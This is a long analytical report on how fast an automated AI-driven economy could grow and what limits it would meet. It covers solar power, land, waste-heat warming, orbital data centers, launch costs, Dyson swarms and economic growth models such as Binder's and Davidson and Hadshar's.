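Binder did not try to calculate a minimum copying time for robots and chips, but he thinks they could well be slower to copy than solar panels because they need much longer supply chains and more precise factories. In his article about the whole economy, he found that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change growth, but that result assumes an economy that doubles in about a year. The share of a machine's energy that counts toward each product is proportional to the growth rate, g, so a robot would add about 25 times as much energy to each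 product if the economy doubled every two weeks instead.

Delays would affect chips even more. A chip now goes on sale about ten weeks after the factory finishes its wafer. At a 16-day doubling time, energy spent 70 days early counts 2^(70/16) ≈ 21 times as much. Automated factories could shorten the wait, and the robots might work with simpler chips. Binder made a similar choice for his voltage converters, using ordinary silicon switches because silicon carbide grows too slowly, and accepting a converter core 2.7 times as heavy.

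If chips or robots took six months to double, solar power could keep pace, but a shorter payback time would add almost nothing to economic growth. The 13 to 16 days would then indicate spare capacity in the energy sector rather than the pace of the economy. "What growth models assume about machines, energy and demand" covers that pace.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argues that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, since every figure here depends on the assumptions that robots can already do all the work and that their owners reinvest everything.

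The gap between today's technology and the minimal design is still large. An automated system starting with 1 GW would need a little over 13 doublings to reach the 10 TW of the dedicated-GPU scenario. That would take about 14 years with today's solar farms, 13 months if the minimal system doubled every month, and seven months if it doubled every 16 days.

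## Limits set by sunlight, land and waste heat

Solar panels on all of the Earth's land would deliver about 6 PW, or 730 kW per person, which is less than the 1,000 kW per person in Shulman's scenario. Waste heat would probably become a problem sooner, because releasing the roughly 8 PW in that scenario from fission or fusion would warm the planet by roughly 5 to 12 °C. The scenarios of 10 to 20 TW are far below both limits. Space has far more sunlight and room for heat, but rockets can't lift enough equipment to make up a shortfall of this size.

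### From the Sun to the panel

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 W. By the time its light has traveled the 150 million km to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 2.8 × 10^23 m²:

3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 2.8 × 10^23 m² ≈ 1,360 W per square meter

The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of 1.27 × 10^14 m², so it receives about 173 PW, less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The planet's surface has four times the area of the disc, so sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 W/m² over day and night and all latitudes.

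Clouds, air and haze reflect or absorb nearly half of that. A good site on the ground receives about 200 W per square meter on average, of which the thin-film panel in the previous section delivers 40 W.

### Covering all the land

The Earth has about 149 million km² of land:

40 W × 1.49 × 10^14 m² ≈ 6 × 10^15 W = 6 PW
6 PW ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 730 kW each

This figure is generous because it assumes that panels cover Antarctica, mountains, forests, farms and cities with no gaps between them, and that all of this land is as sunny as a good site. Germany gets little more than half as much light. The figure is also for power at the panel. The previous section found that a field needs about 50% more panels to make up for losses in batteries and power lines. Those losses would cut the total to about 4 PW, or 490 kW per person.

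At 40 W per square meter, capturing 5% of sunlight, the low end of Shulman's range, would take 250 million km² of panels, or 1.7 times Earth's land area. Capturing 10%, the high end, would take 500 million km², almost the planet's entire surface, so his scenario relies on panels that produce more power per square meter.

A million watts per person would take 8.2 PW, about 2.2 PW more than land panels could supply. Cells with 34% efficiency could close the gap. That is above the laboratory record for such thin films but below the theoretical limit of about 46% for a cell with two light-absorbing layers. Alternatively, panels at sea would have to cover another 56 million km², about 15% of the oceans, and survive salt and storms. Fission and fusion need little land, but they add more heat.

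Land does not seriously limit the smaller scenarios. Supplying 10 to 20 TW around the clock would take 375,000 to 750,000 km² of panels, including the extra needed to cover storage and transmission losses. That is between the areas of Germany and Chile, or 0.25 to 0.5% of all land. Panels covering the whole Sahara would deliver about 0.37 PW, some 18 times today's total energy use. In these scenarios, permits and construction speed matter much more than the supply of sunlight.

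### Years to the limit

The formula from the first section gives the time it would take for energy use to grow from today's 20.8 TW to 6 PW:

t = ln(6,000 ÷ 20.8) ÷ g = 5.66 ÷ g

At the 2025 growth rate of 1.3%, that would take more than 400 years. It would take about 190 years at 3% a year, 38 years at 15%, and just over eight years if energy use doubled annually.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make the same point with a series of larger limits. They write the time to reach a limit as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use.

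| Limit | k | Years at 3% a year | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat raises the surface to 100 °C | 10 | 330 | 67 |
| All deuterium in the oceans, used for fusion | 20 to 22 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium in the estimate. But when energy use grows exponentially, the time a resource lasts increases only with the logarithm of its size. At 15% annual growth, finding ten times as much energy delays the limit by only 15 years.

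The arithmetic is correct, but the 15% case is a poor forecast. It applies the recent growth rate of data centers, which use a tiny share of the world's energy, to the 633 EJ the whole world uses each year. If only data centers grew at 15%, starting from 485 TWh a year, the formula would give about 106 years to the heat limit instead of 67. Nachtrieb and Smith also run a simulation with 15% growth for AI and 2% for everything else, in which solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and deuterium runs out around 2200. The simulation leaves out warming, so fusion keeps expanding for decades after its heat would have made the planet uninhabitable.

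Both versions fix the growth rates in advance, so the rates don't respond to the things Nachtrieb and Smith say could slow growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. The solar limit also assumes that all the sunlight reaching the Earth is collected without loss. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step" if AI's growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which plans to build data centers in orbit.

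### Waste heat

The Earth loses the heat from human energy use only by radiating infrared into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Extra heat therefore raises the temperature until the outgoing radiation balances it.

Human energy use, now 20.8 TW, averages 0.04 W per square meter over the Earth's 510 million km². Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7 W per square meter (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*), so direct heating is a very small part of present warming. Direct heating matters more locally. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives 2005 averages of 0.39 W per square meter for the continental US and 0.68 for western Europe, up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

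Shulman's scenario would release much more:

8.2 × 10^15 W ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 m² ≈ 16 W per square meter

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.9 W per square meter, so this is equivalent to about four doublings.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing incoming and outgoing energy for the whole planet. If Q is the added heat per square meter, S the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 W per square meter), A the fraction the Earth reflects (0.3) and T the present average temperature (288 K, or 15 °C), then

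warming = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (S × (1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1].

For Q = 16, this gives 288 × (1.067^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 4.7 °C.

The true figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The same formula gives 1.2 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, while climate scientists' best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If feedbacks amplified the warming from waste heat by the same factor, 8.2 PW would warm the planet by about 12 °C, with a range of 10 to 16 °C.

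| Heat released | Per person | Per square meter of Earth | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8 TW (today) | 2.5 kW | 0.04 W | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 12 kW | 0.2 W | 0.06 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1 PW | 120 kW | 2 W | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 8.2 PW | 1,000 kW | 16 W | 4.7 °C | 12 °C |

Keeping warming from waste heat below 1 °C would limit heat release to between 0.7 and 1.7 PW, or about 80 to 200 kW per person. That is 30 to 80 times today's energy use, but well below a million watts per person.

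### What climate models find

In *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions*, Steiglechner (2018) added direct heating to three climate models, ranging from a single equation for the whole Earth to a simplified simulation with oceans and sea ice. In these models, direct heating at its 2010 level of 0.034 W per square meter warms the planet by 0.010 to 0.016 °C. A gradual tenfold increase adds another 0.1 to 0.2 °C. If warming stayed proportional to heat, 16 W per square meter would cause about 5 to 10 °C of warming, and somewhat more once the oceans had finished warming.

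Mark Flanner's 2009 simulations used a more detailed climate model. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Skeptical Science, waste heat warmed whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in one scenario for 2100, but had no significant continental effect at present levels or those projected for 2040. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against Flanner's results. At 1.2 W per square meter, the level in industrialized regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations.

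The models agree fairly well for small amounts of heat, but there is little evidence for large ones. An added 16 W per square meter is about 50 times the heat added in Steiglechner's tenfold increase. Feedbacks may grow or shrink as the planet warms, and some changes, such as the loss of ice sheets, would be hard to reverse. The 5 to 12 °C range is therefore a rough estimate, with more uncertainty on the high side.

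Even the lower end would be very dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet would start to lose its water to space.

This means Nachtrieb and Smith's paper puts the 100 °C limit far too late, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out. At 15% growth in total energy use, heat release would reach 8.2 PW in 40 years, not 67. The paper's calculation also starts from 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, instead of the surface temperature of 288 K. Correcting the starting temperature alone shortens the 67 years to 62.

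Slower growth in energy use would also heat the planet, but over centuries. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who assumed that rich countries' use of non-renewable energy grows 1% a year and that poorer countries' use grows about 5% until they catch up. Under these assumptions, waste heat would warm the planet by 3 °C in about 320 years and 10 °C in about 450, even without carbon dioxide emissions.

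The heat would also be spread unevenly, which a global average doesn't show. If each of Germany's 84 million people used a million watts within the country, they would release about 235 W per square meter, roughly twice the sunlight that falls there. Densely populated countries would have to do most of their computing and manufacturing elsewhere.

### Nuclear heat and solar heat

All the energy released by a fission or fusion plant is new heat, because it would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Fusion therefore solves the problem of fuel supply but not the problem of waste heat. Plants that boil water to drive turbines turn only about a third of this energy into electricity. If the million watts per person were electricity from such plants, they would release about 25 PW in total, or 48 W per square meter, and the planet would warm by about 13 °C even without feedbacks.

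Sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel converts some of the light to electricity, which turns into heat wherever people use it, and the rest warms the panel. The only new heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam express this as

added heat = P × (A − R) ÷ (1 − R),

where P is the sunlight the panels absorb, A is the fraction that the surface reflected before, and R is the fraction that the panels reflect. For A = 0.3 and perfectly black panels, the added heat is 30% of P.

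If panels turned all the sunlight they absorbed into electricity, solar power would add 0.3 W of heat for each watt. Real panels do worse. At 40 W delivered from 200 W of sunlight, each watt takes 5 W of light. If the land reflects 25% and the panels reflect 10%, each watt delivered adds

5 W × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.75 W of heat.

Solar panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, and the extra heat is a quarter of the heat from a nuclear plant. Panels on all the land would add up to 4.5 PW of heat, or nearly 9 W per square meter of the Earth's surface. That exceeds the forcing from two doublings of carbon dioxide, and would warm the planet by about 2.6 °C without feedbacks and nearly 7 °C with them. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because clouds and air absorb some of the light that the ground reflects.

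The heat that solar panels add depends heavily on where they are. Bright desert reflects 35% or more of the light, so each watt from a desert panel could add over 1 W of heat. Forest is nearly as dark as a panel, and open sea is darker, so panels there would add almost no heat or even cool the planet slightly. More efficient cells also help, because they deliver the same power from a smaller area. Balbi and Lingam note that studies of solar farms have found local warming in some places and cooling in others, partly because panels change how heat moves between the ground and the air.

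Steiglechner concludes that a shift to renewable energy without nuclear power would eliminate the climate impact of direct heating, however much energy use grew. This is nearly true for wind and hydropower, whose energy would have turned into heat anyway, and for solar power at a scale similar to today's, but not for solar panels covering a large share of the land.

### Sunlight and cooling in orbit

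Moving computers into orbit would remove the limits set by land and waste heat on Earth. A satellite in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night gets nearly constant sunlight at 1,360 W per square meter, about seven times the average at a good site on the ground. It needs few batteries and no land. The chips' heat would go into space, and only data would come down. Beaming the power to the ground instead would add nearly all of it to the Earth as new heat.

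Cooling is harder in orbit than on Earth in one respect. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

power per square meter = ε × 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4,

where ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. A flat radiator has two sides. At 330 K (57 °C), it sheds

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 330^4 ≈ 1,210 W per square meter,

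so a megawatt of computing needs about 830 m². At 27 °C it would need 1,210 m², and at 87 °C only 580 m². Heat from the Sun and the Earth raises these figures.

SpaceX's planned computing satellites, called Starmind, are a useful check. Each will carry a version of Nvidia's Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, that sheds about 200 kW of heat and needs solar panels the size of three tennis courts, according to the Russian report *«Кибергалактика» Маска и Хуанга получит солнечные панели размером с три теннисных корта* (2026). The radiators cover 110 m² and have two sides, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To shed 200 kW, they would have to run at

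(200,000 W ÷ 220 m² ÷ 0.9 ÷ 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 365 K, or 92 °C.

That is far hotter than the water that usually cools chips on the ground. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) described an earlier 150 kW design, which would need 67 °C. SpaceX may have enlarged the radiators since publishing that area, or the satellites may have to run below full power much of the time. Either way, the radiators have only about a seventh of the area of the solar panels, so cooling is a difficult engineering problem but not a fundamental barrier.

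### Launch mass

Weight is the bigger obstacle. SpaceX has not said how heavy the satellites will be, but the Russian report *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026) estimates 30 to 50 satellites per flight, each averaging 160 to 210 kW and peaking at about 250 kW. SpaceX aims to lift at least 100 tonnes per flight on Starship, its largest rocket. At that payload, each satellite would weigh 2 to 3.3 tonnes, or roughly 10 to 20 kg per kilowatt of average power.

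Launching an orbital data center that weighs 10 to 20 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $15,000 to $30,000 per kilowatt at $1,500 per kilogram, about the lowest list price for a large rocket today. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about the same as the gas plant that a data center on the ground would need to generate its own power ($2,500 to $3,300). A data center in orbit would avoid the cost of fuel and the wait for turbines and grid connections, but these launch costs exclude the solar panels, radiators and satellite itself, and failed chips would be hard to repair.

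Google thinks the cost of launching and running a data center in space could eventually become comparable to the cost on the ground, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google to launch satellites equipped with its TPU AI chips in 2027* (2025). Launch prices would first have to fall several-fold, which would require companies to reuse rockets far more often than they do now.

### Projects under way

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. A public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy use in 1964, and a Type II civilization on his scale uses the entire energy output of its star.

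Amazon's satellite company, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all petitioned against SpaceX's plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Their concerns included collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit at the end of their lives, and debris that could hurt people on the ground. SpaceX argued in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that abundant solar energy and radiative cooling would allow it to meet the surging demand for AI computing.

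The FCC approved the plan on November 25, 2026, with deadlines and conditions on debris. The satellites will orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, and SpaceX has promised to test each one at a lower altitude first. The company loses the license if no satellite is working by November 25, 2033. On December 1, Nvidia presented the rack it designed with SpaceX for the satellites, and the first one should go up in 2027, according to Space.com's *The heart of Starmind*.

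Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025) announced a similar research project, which would link solar-powered satellites carrying Google's AI chips. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune in April that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, planned to launch a prototype in 2027. The schedule seems to have moved up, because *The heart of Starmind* reports that Google and the startup Starcloud have already launched pathfinder satellites. Blue Origin and Cowboy Space also plan data centers in orbit.

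A million Starmind satellites would draw 160 to 210 GW on average, three to four times what all the world's data centers draw today. At 30 to 50 satellites per flight, launching them would take 20,000 to 33,000 flights. SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, set in 2025 with a much smaller rocket. At that rate, the launches would take 120 to 200 years. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, is aiming for 30 Starship flights a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year, which would put a million satellites in orbit in two to three years. If satellites last about five years, as SpaceX's internet satellites do, replacing them would take 4,000 to 6,700 flights every year.

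Moving computing to orbit does not help with the supply of chips. The full constellation would need 72 million Rubin GPUs, or about 200 GW of AI chips, which is as much as Dylan Patel thinks the world's lithography machines could support in all of 2030.

Rockets from Earth could not close the gap in Shulman's scenario. Putting 8.2 PW in orbit at 10 to 20 kg per kilowatt would mean lifting 80 to 160 billion tonnes. At 30 flights a day carrying 100 tonnes each, that would take about 75,000 to 150,000 years. Much lighter satellites and larger rockets might cut this by a factor of 100, but it would still take centuries. An industry of that size would have to make its equipment in space, using material from the Moon, asteroids or other planets.

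### Collecting most of the Sun's output

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with solar collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so later designs use a swarm of collectors in separate orbits. In their interview, Wiblin and Shulman discuss the rest of the solar system having about two billion times Earth's energy supply and capacity to shed heat. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five powers of ten with energy collected on Earth, and by about nine more if collectors in space captured all the Sun's output.

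Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would take 44 doublings:

3.8 × 10^26 W ÷ 2.08 × 10^13 W ≈ 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 2^44

About eight of these doublings would happen before panels covered the land, and the other 36 would have to happen mostly in space. After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth must slow once sustaining it would require the edge of the occupied region to move faster than light. At 15% a year, this happens when the region has a radius of 20 light-years, about 33 years after a civilization starts using all of the Sun's output.

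Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford University, made the best-known study of how to build such a swarm. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) describes how they combined a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe. The swarm would power the probe launches, and its construction relies on a feedback loop in which collectors power the mining of material for more collectors.

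Physically, a planet could supply enough material, and the Sun enough energy, to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Mercury is the obvious choice because it is close to the Sun and has weak gravity and no thick atmosphere. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10^30 J, which the Sun emits in 80 minutes. Its mass would be enough for almost 8 kg of collector per square meter of a sphere at its distance from the Sun. A silicon panel weighs about 1.5 times as much per square meter, while the thin film in the previous section weighs only about one-eightieth as much.

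These figures show that energy and mass would not prevent the project, but they give little indication of whether anyone could carry it out. The argument depends on machines that can mine, refine and build everything they need, including their own replacements, without supplies from Earth. They would have to do this for decades on a planet whose daytime surface is hotter than an oven. The argument also depends on the owners continuing to reinvest nearly all the energy, on someone wanting the result, and on no government or rival stopping them from dismantling a planet.

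The time estimate depends mainly on how quickly the machines can copy themselves. Thirty-six doublings would take 36 years at one a year, but 360 years if each took a decade.

Denain and Ho, of Epoch AI, defend such studies but want more of them to state their assumptions about AI. They propose asking, for example, how much sooner a technology would arrive with a large number of AI systems as good as human experts, and how the answer would change if those systems worked a hundred times faster. They accept that the successful examples are a selected group, since failed studies are easy to forget. They also say these studies are better at showing that a plausible route exists than at predicting when anyone will take it.

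The only public study identified that adds explicit assumptions about AI describes the thin-film solar design from the previous section. That design is for the Earth's surface and uses plastic sheets. Each of its 36 manufacturing processes would need a counterpart that works on Mercury.

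## What growth models assume about machines, energy and demand

A fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year if it reinvested everything, though its electricity supply would take about four years to double the first time. Damon Binder calculated these figures from today's production methods, assuming no new technology beyond AI and robots that can do all the work. The figures also assume that owners want to keep building and that all industries can expand together. Economists who doubt these conditions expect far less growth, and one well-known estimate is that AI will add only about 1% to output over a decade.

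### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could expand if it put everything it produced back into production. If x is a list of what every industry produces in a year, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Ax is the output that industries use up, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so an economy growing at rate g has to add gKx of new equipment each year. The equation leaves no output for consumers. The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

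Take an economy in which one industry makes machines, another supplies energy, and both use machines to do it. Making a machine takes one unit of energy. Turning out one machine a year keeps one machine busy, supplying one unit of energy a year takes a quarter of a machine, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy has 1,000 machines, it grows fastest with 800 of them making machines and 200 supplying energy:

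machines made: 800 a year, needing 800 units of energy
energy supplied: 200 ÷ 0.25 = 800 units
machines left after replacing worn-out ones: 800 − 100 = 700
growth rate: 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7 a year, or a doubling time of about one year

If supplying energy took four times as many machines, as it might with solar panels and batteries, half of all machines would be needed for it. The economy would then make 500 machines a year, 100 of them replacements, and double every 1.7 years. If supplying energy took no machines, the growth rate would rise only from 0.7 to 0.9 a year, because making machines also takes time.

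### Binder's estimate for the United States

Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes this calculation with 398 US industries, using the government's 2017 input-output tables and records of how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If labor were free, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year at factories' current hours, and 0.85 if they ran around the clock with normal stops for maintenance.

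Machine labor would not be free, so Binder adds an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centers. He assumes that a robot with a $30,000 body does the physical work of about four full-time employees. An eight-GPU server does the thinking for about 130 employees, if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and costs $425,000 with its share of the building. He then adds other costs one at a time:

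| Assumption added, with factories running around the clock | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips replace labor | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Owners consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

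The figure of 0.79 depends on cheap robots and chips. If both cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to about 18. Binder's August 2026 article suggests a much smaller effect.

Energy matters more, because the 0.79 comes from an economy that burns fossil fuels. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, by Binder's estimate, and only about 1,500 billion remain. At the costs forecast for 2030, an economy that ran on solar power with four hours of batteries would grow at 0.45 a year. Nuclear power would allow 0.50. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage can't run a factory through the night. The thin-film system in "How quickly a solar power system can pay back and copy itself" would remove most of this loss of growth if it worked.

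In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also tested the effect of free energy. The growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limited growth.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes those higher rates to changes in how industries work. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Equipment can be cheaper and shorter-lived, for the same reason that Binder's solar panels can. Old methods also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel. The growth rate that the US economy could reach with free labor has more than halved since 1947, as companies spent more on machines to save labor.

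Binder used a computer to choose the cheapest method of producing each of 97 goods from tables for five years between 1947 and 2017. His central estimate for Part 3 is a growth rate of one to two per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. It is less reliable than his Part 1 estimate because many of the goods changed over the decades and he had to compare their value instead of their quantity.

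### The first few years

The US doesn't have the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and much of the rest is services that don't help to build factories. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simpler version with 71 industries to calculate the quickest route from the actual mix to the fastest-growing one while people consume as much as they do now.

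Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities, mainly electricity, take much longer:

| Size of electricity supply | Factories keep present hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Electricity supply grows slowly because the industry is already large and takes a lot of equipment to expand. With construction delays and realistic saving rates, the first doubling takes four to five years even if factories run around the clock.

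A simpler model shows why a small start would not delay growth much. Suppose investors put a share s of the economy's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If each unit of yearly output needs v units of equipment, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

t = ln(1 + gv/s) ÷ g.

Binder finds that this takes about five years if investors put in 13% of US output, the share that now goes into physical capital, and about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because the time depends on the logarithm of the investment.

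If the whole world's energy use followed the table, then 10 to 15 years after full automation it would reach 6 PW, the amount that solar panels on all land could deliver. Giving everyone a dedicated GPU would need at least 10 TW. That would take four to six years if the world's other electricity use stayed the same.

These times are probably too short for the first doubling. Doubling electricity in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the world's rate in 2025, and a gas turbine ordered today would arrive after the model's first doubling. Binder's calculation also assumes a planner sends every machine to the best place from the first day. Binder accepts that early builders would take longer while they learned, but notes that the economy might already have shifted towards machinery by the time AI could do all the work.

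### Three stages and a faster finish

Davidson and Hadshar describe a similar expansion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect three overlapping stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones whose cameras and microphones follow what each worker does. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these make a twelvefold increase, which they round down to tenfold. Their tripling from better-run companies looks high next to Binder's estimate of about 17%. He starts from data in which a leading factory produces about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

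Robots then replace human workers and make more robots. US manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 (the note has billions, evidently a slip), so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that equipment and those buildings. Running factories day and night, with better management by AI, would shorten this to about a year. Binder and a colleague suggested this method, so its agreement with Binder's own result is not independent evidence.

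Davidson and Hadshar's other method compares a robot's earnings with its price. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly is expensive, which brings the doubling time back to a year or two. AI could then cut it to about a year by making engineering and management cheaper.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things in bulk. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double as quickly.

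The growth rate rises because production gets cheaper with experience. If robots follow the average for the whole economy, their growth rate doubles with every three doublings in their number. If the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 and the three after that take 0.75. The total never exceeds six years, so the formula gives an infinite number of robots by then, and something must stop this growth first.

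Energy could be that limit. Going from a yearly doubling to a daily one takes about 25 doublings at this rate of learning, which would turn ten million robots into about 470 trillion. At 1 kW each, they would need nearly three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Davidson and Hadshar calculated that doubling times could fall below a day before robots filled the planet. That would require faster learning than in the economy as a whole, or much smaller machines.

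### A model that includes investment

The models by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar mostly assume that AI can already do the work. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) instead makes the arrival of AI depend on the money spent on it. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the computing used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. As AI does more tasks, output rises, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. Investors in the model look ahead when deciding how much to invest, and investing very quickly costs extra.

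This makes GATE better suited to studying when growth might speed up and why companies would invest before AI earned much. But it describes the economy with a few totals, so it can't show whether transformers or machine tools would run short, as Binder's tables can. Both kinds of model also lack evidence from an economy in which machines did nearly all the work.

### When machines can't replace energy

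The possibility of a shortage depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and often describe it with the formula

Y = (aK^r + bE^r)^(1/r),

where Y is output, K is machines, E is energy, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). When r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and adding machines makes K^r smaller. However many machines there are, output can't rise above b^(1/r) × E.

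To see how this works, set today's output, machines and energy to 1 each, and suppose that energy accounts for 5% of costs, so b is 0.05 and a is 0.95. With r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/K + 0.05/E).

With ten times as many machines and the same energy, output is 1 ÷ (0.095 + 0.05) ≈ 6.9 times today's. With 100 times as many it is 17 times, and with unlimited machines it is 20 times. Other elasticities give very different ceilings:

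| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the machines | With 100 times | Ceiling with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 66 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | None |

The ceiling rises in proportion to energy, so it doesn't stop growth in an economy that can build more power plants. Binder's model assumes fixed production methods, the strictest case, with an elasticity of zero. Its economy still doubles in one to two years because machines can expand the energy supply too.

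Once energy use reaches a limit, how far output can grow depends on how easily machines can substitute for energy. If waste heat limited energy use to 1 PW, about 48 times today's level, unlimited machines could raise output to about 960 times today's with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only to about 100 times with an elasticity of 0.2.

Historical evidence suggests that machines replace very little energy in the short run. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that the short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs in the US was close to zero. The long-run elasticity was much higher because companies responded to high energy prices by developing energy-saving technology.

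How much more energy-efficient machines can become depends on the work they do. Metal plants already use fairly close to the minimum energy physically required, while chips can still improve a lot. An economy that mostly computes could therefore increase its output more on a fixed energy supply than one that mostly makes steel.

Economies have escaped such a limit before. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* describes research on Britain, where until 1600 wages rose only when the population fell, because farmland was scarce. The researchers attribute much of the rapid growth around 1800 to production that depended less on land. The example is encouraging, but Britain reduced its dependence on land partly by burning coal, which increased its need for energy.

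### Work that people still do

The same arithmetic applies to human labor, which an economy can't expand at will. Binder argues that a few tasks left to people would not limit growth much at first. If AI did all but one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, and output could rise 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years. Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by then, which is plausible but doesn't follow from his calculation.

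The economists Jones and Tonetti reach the less dramatic conclusion that growth speeds up very slowly as AI does more. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that hold back everything else.

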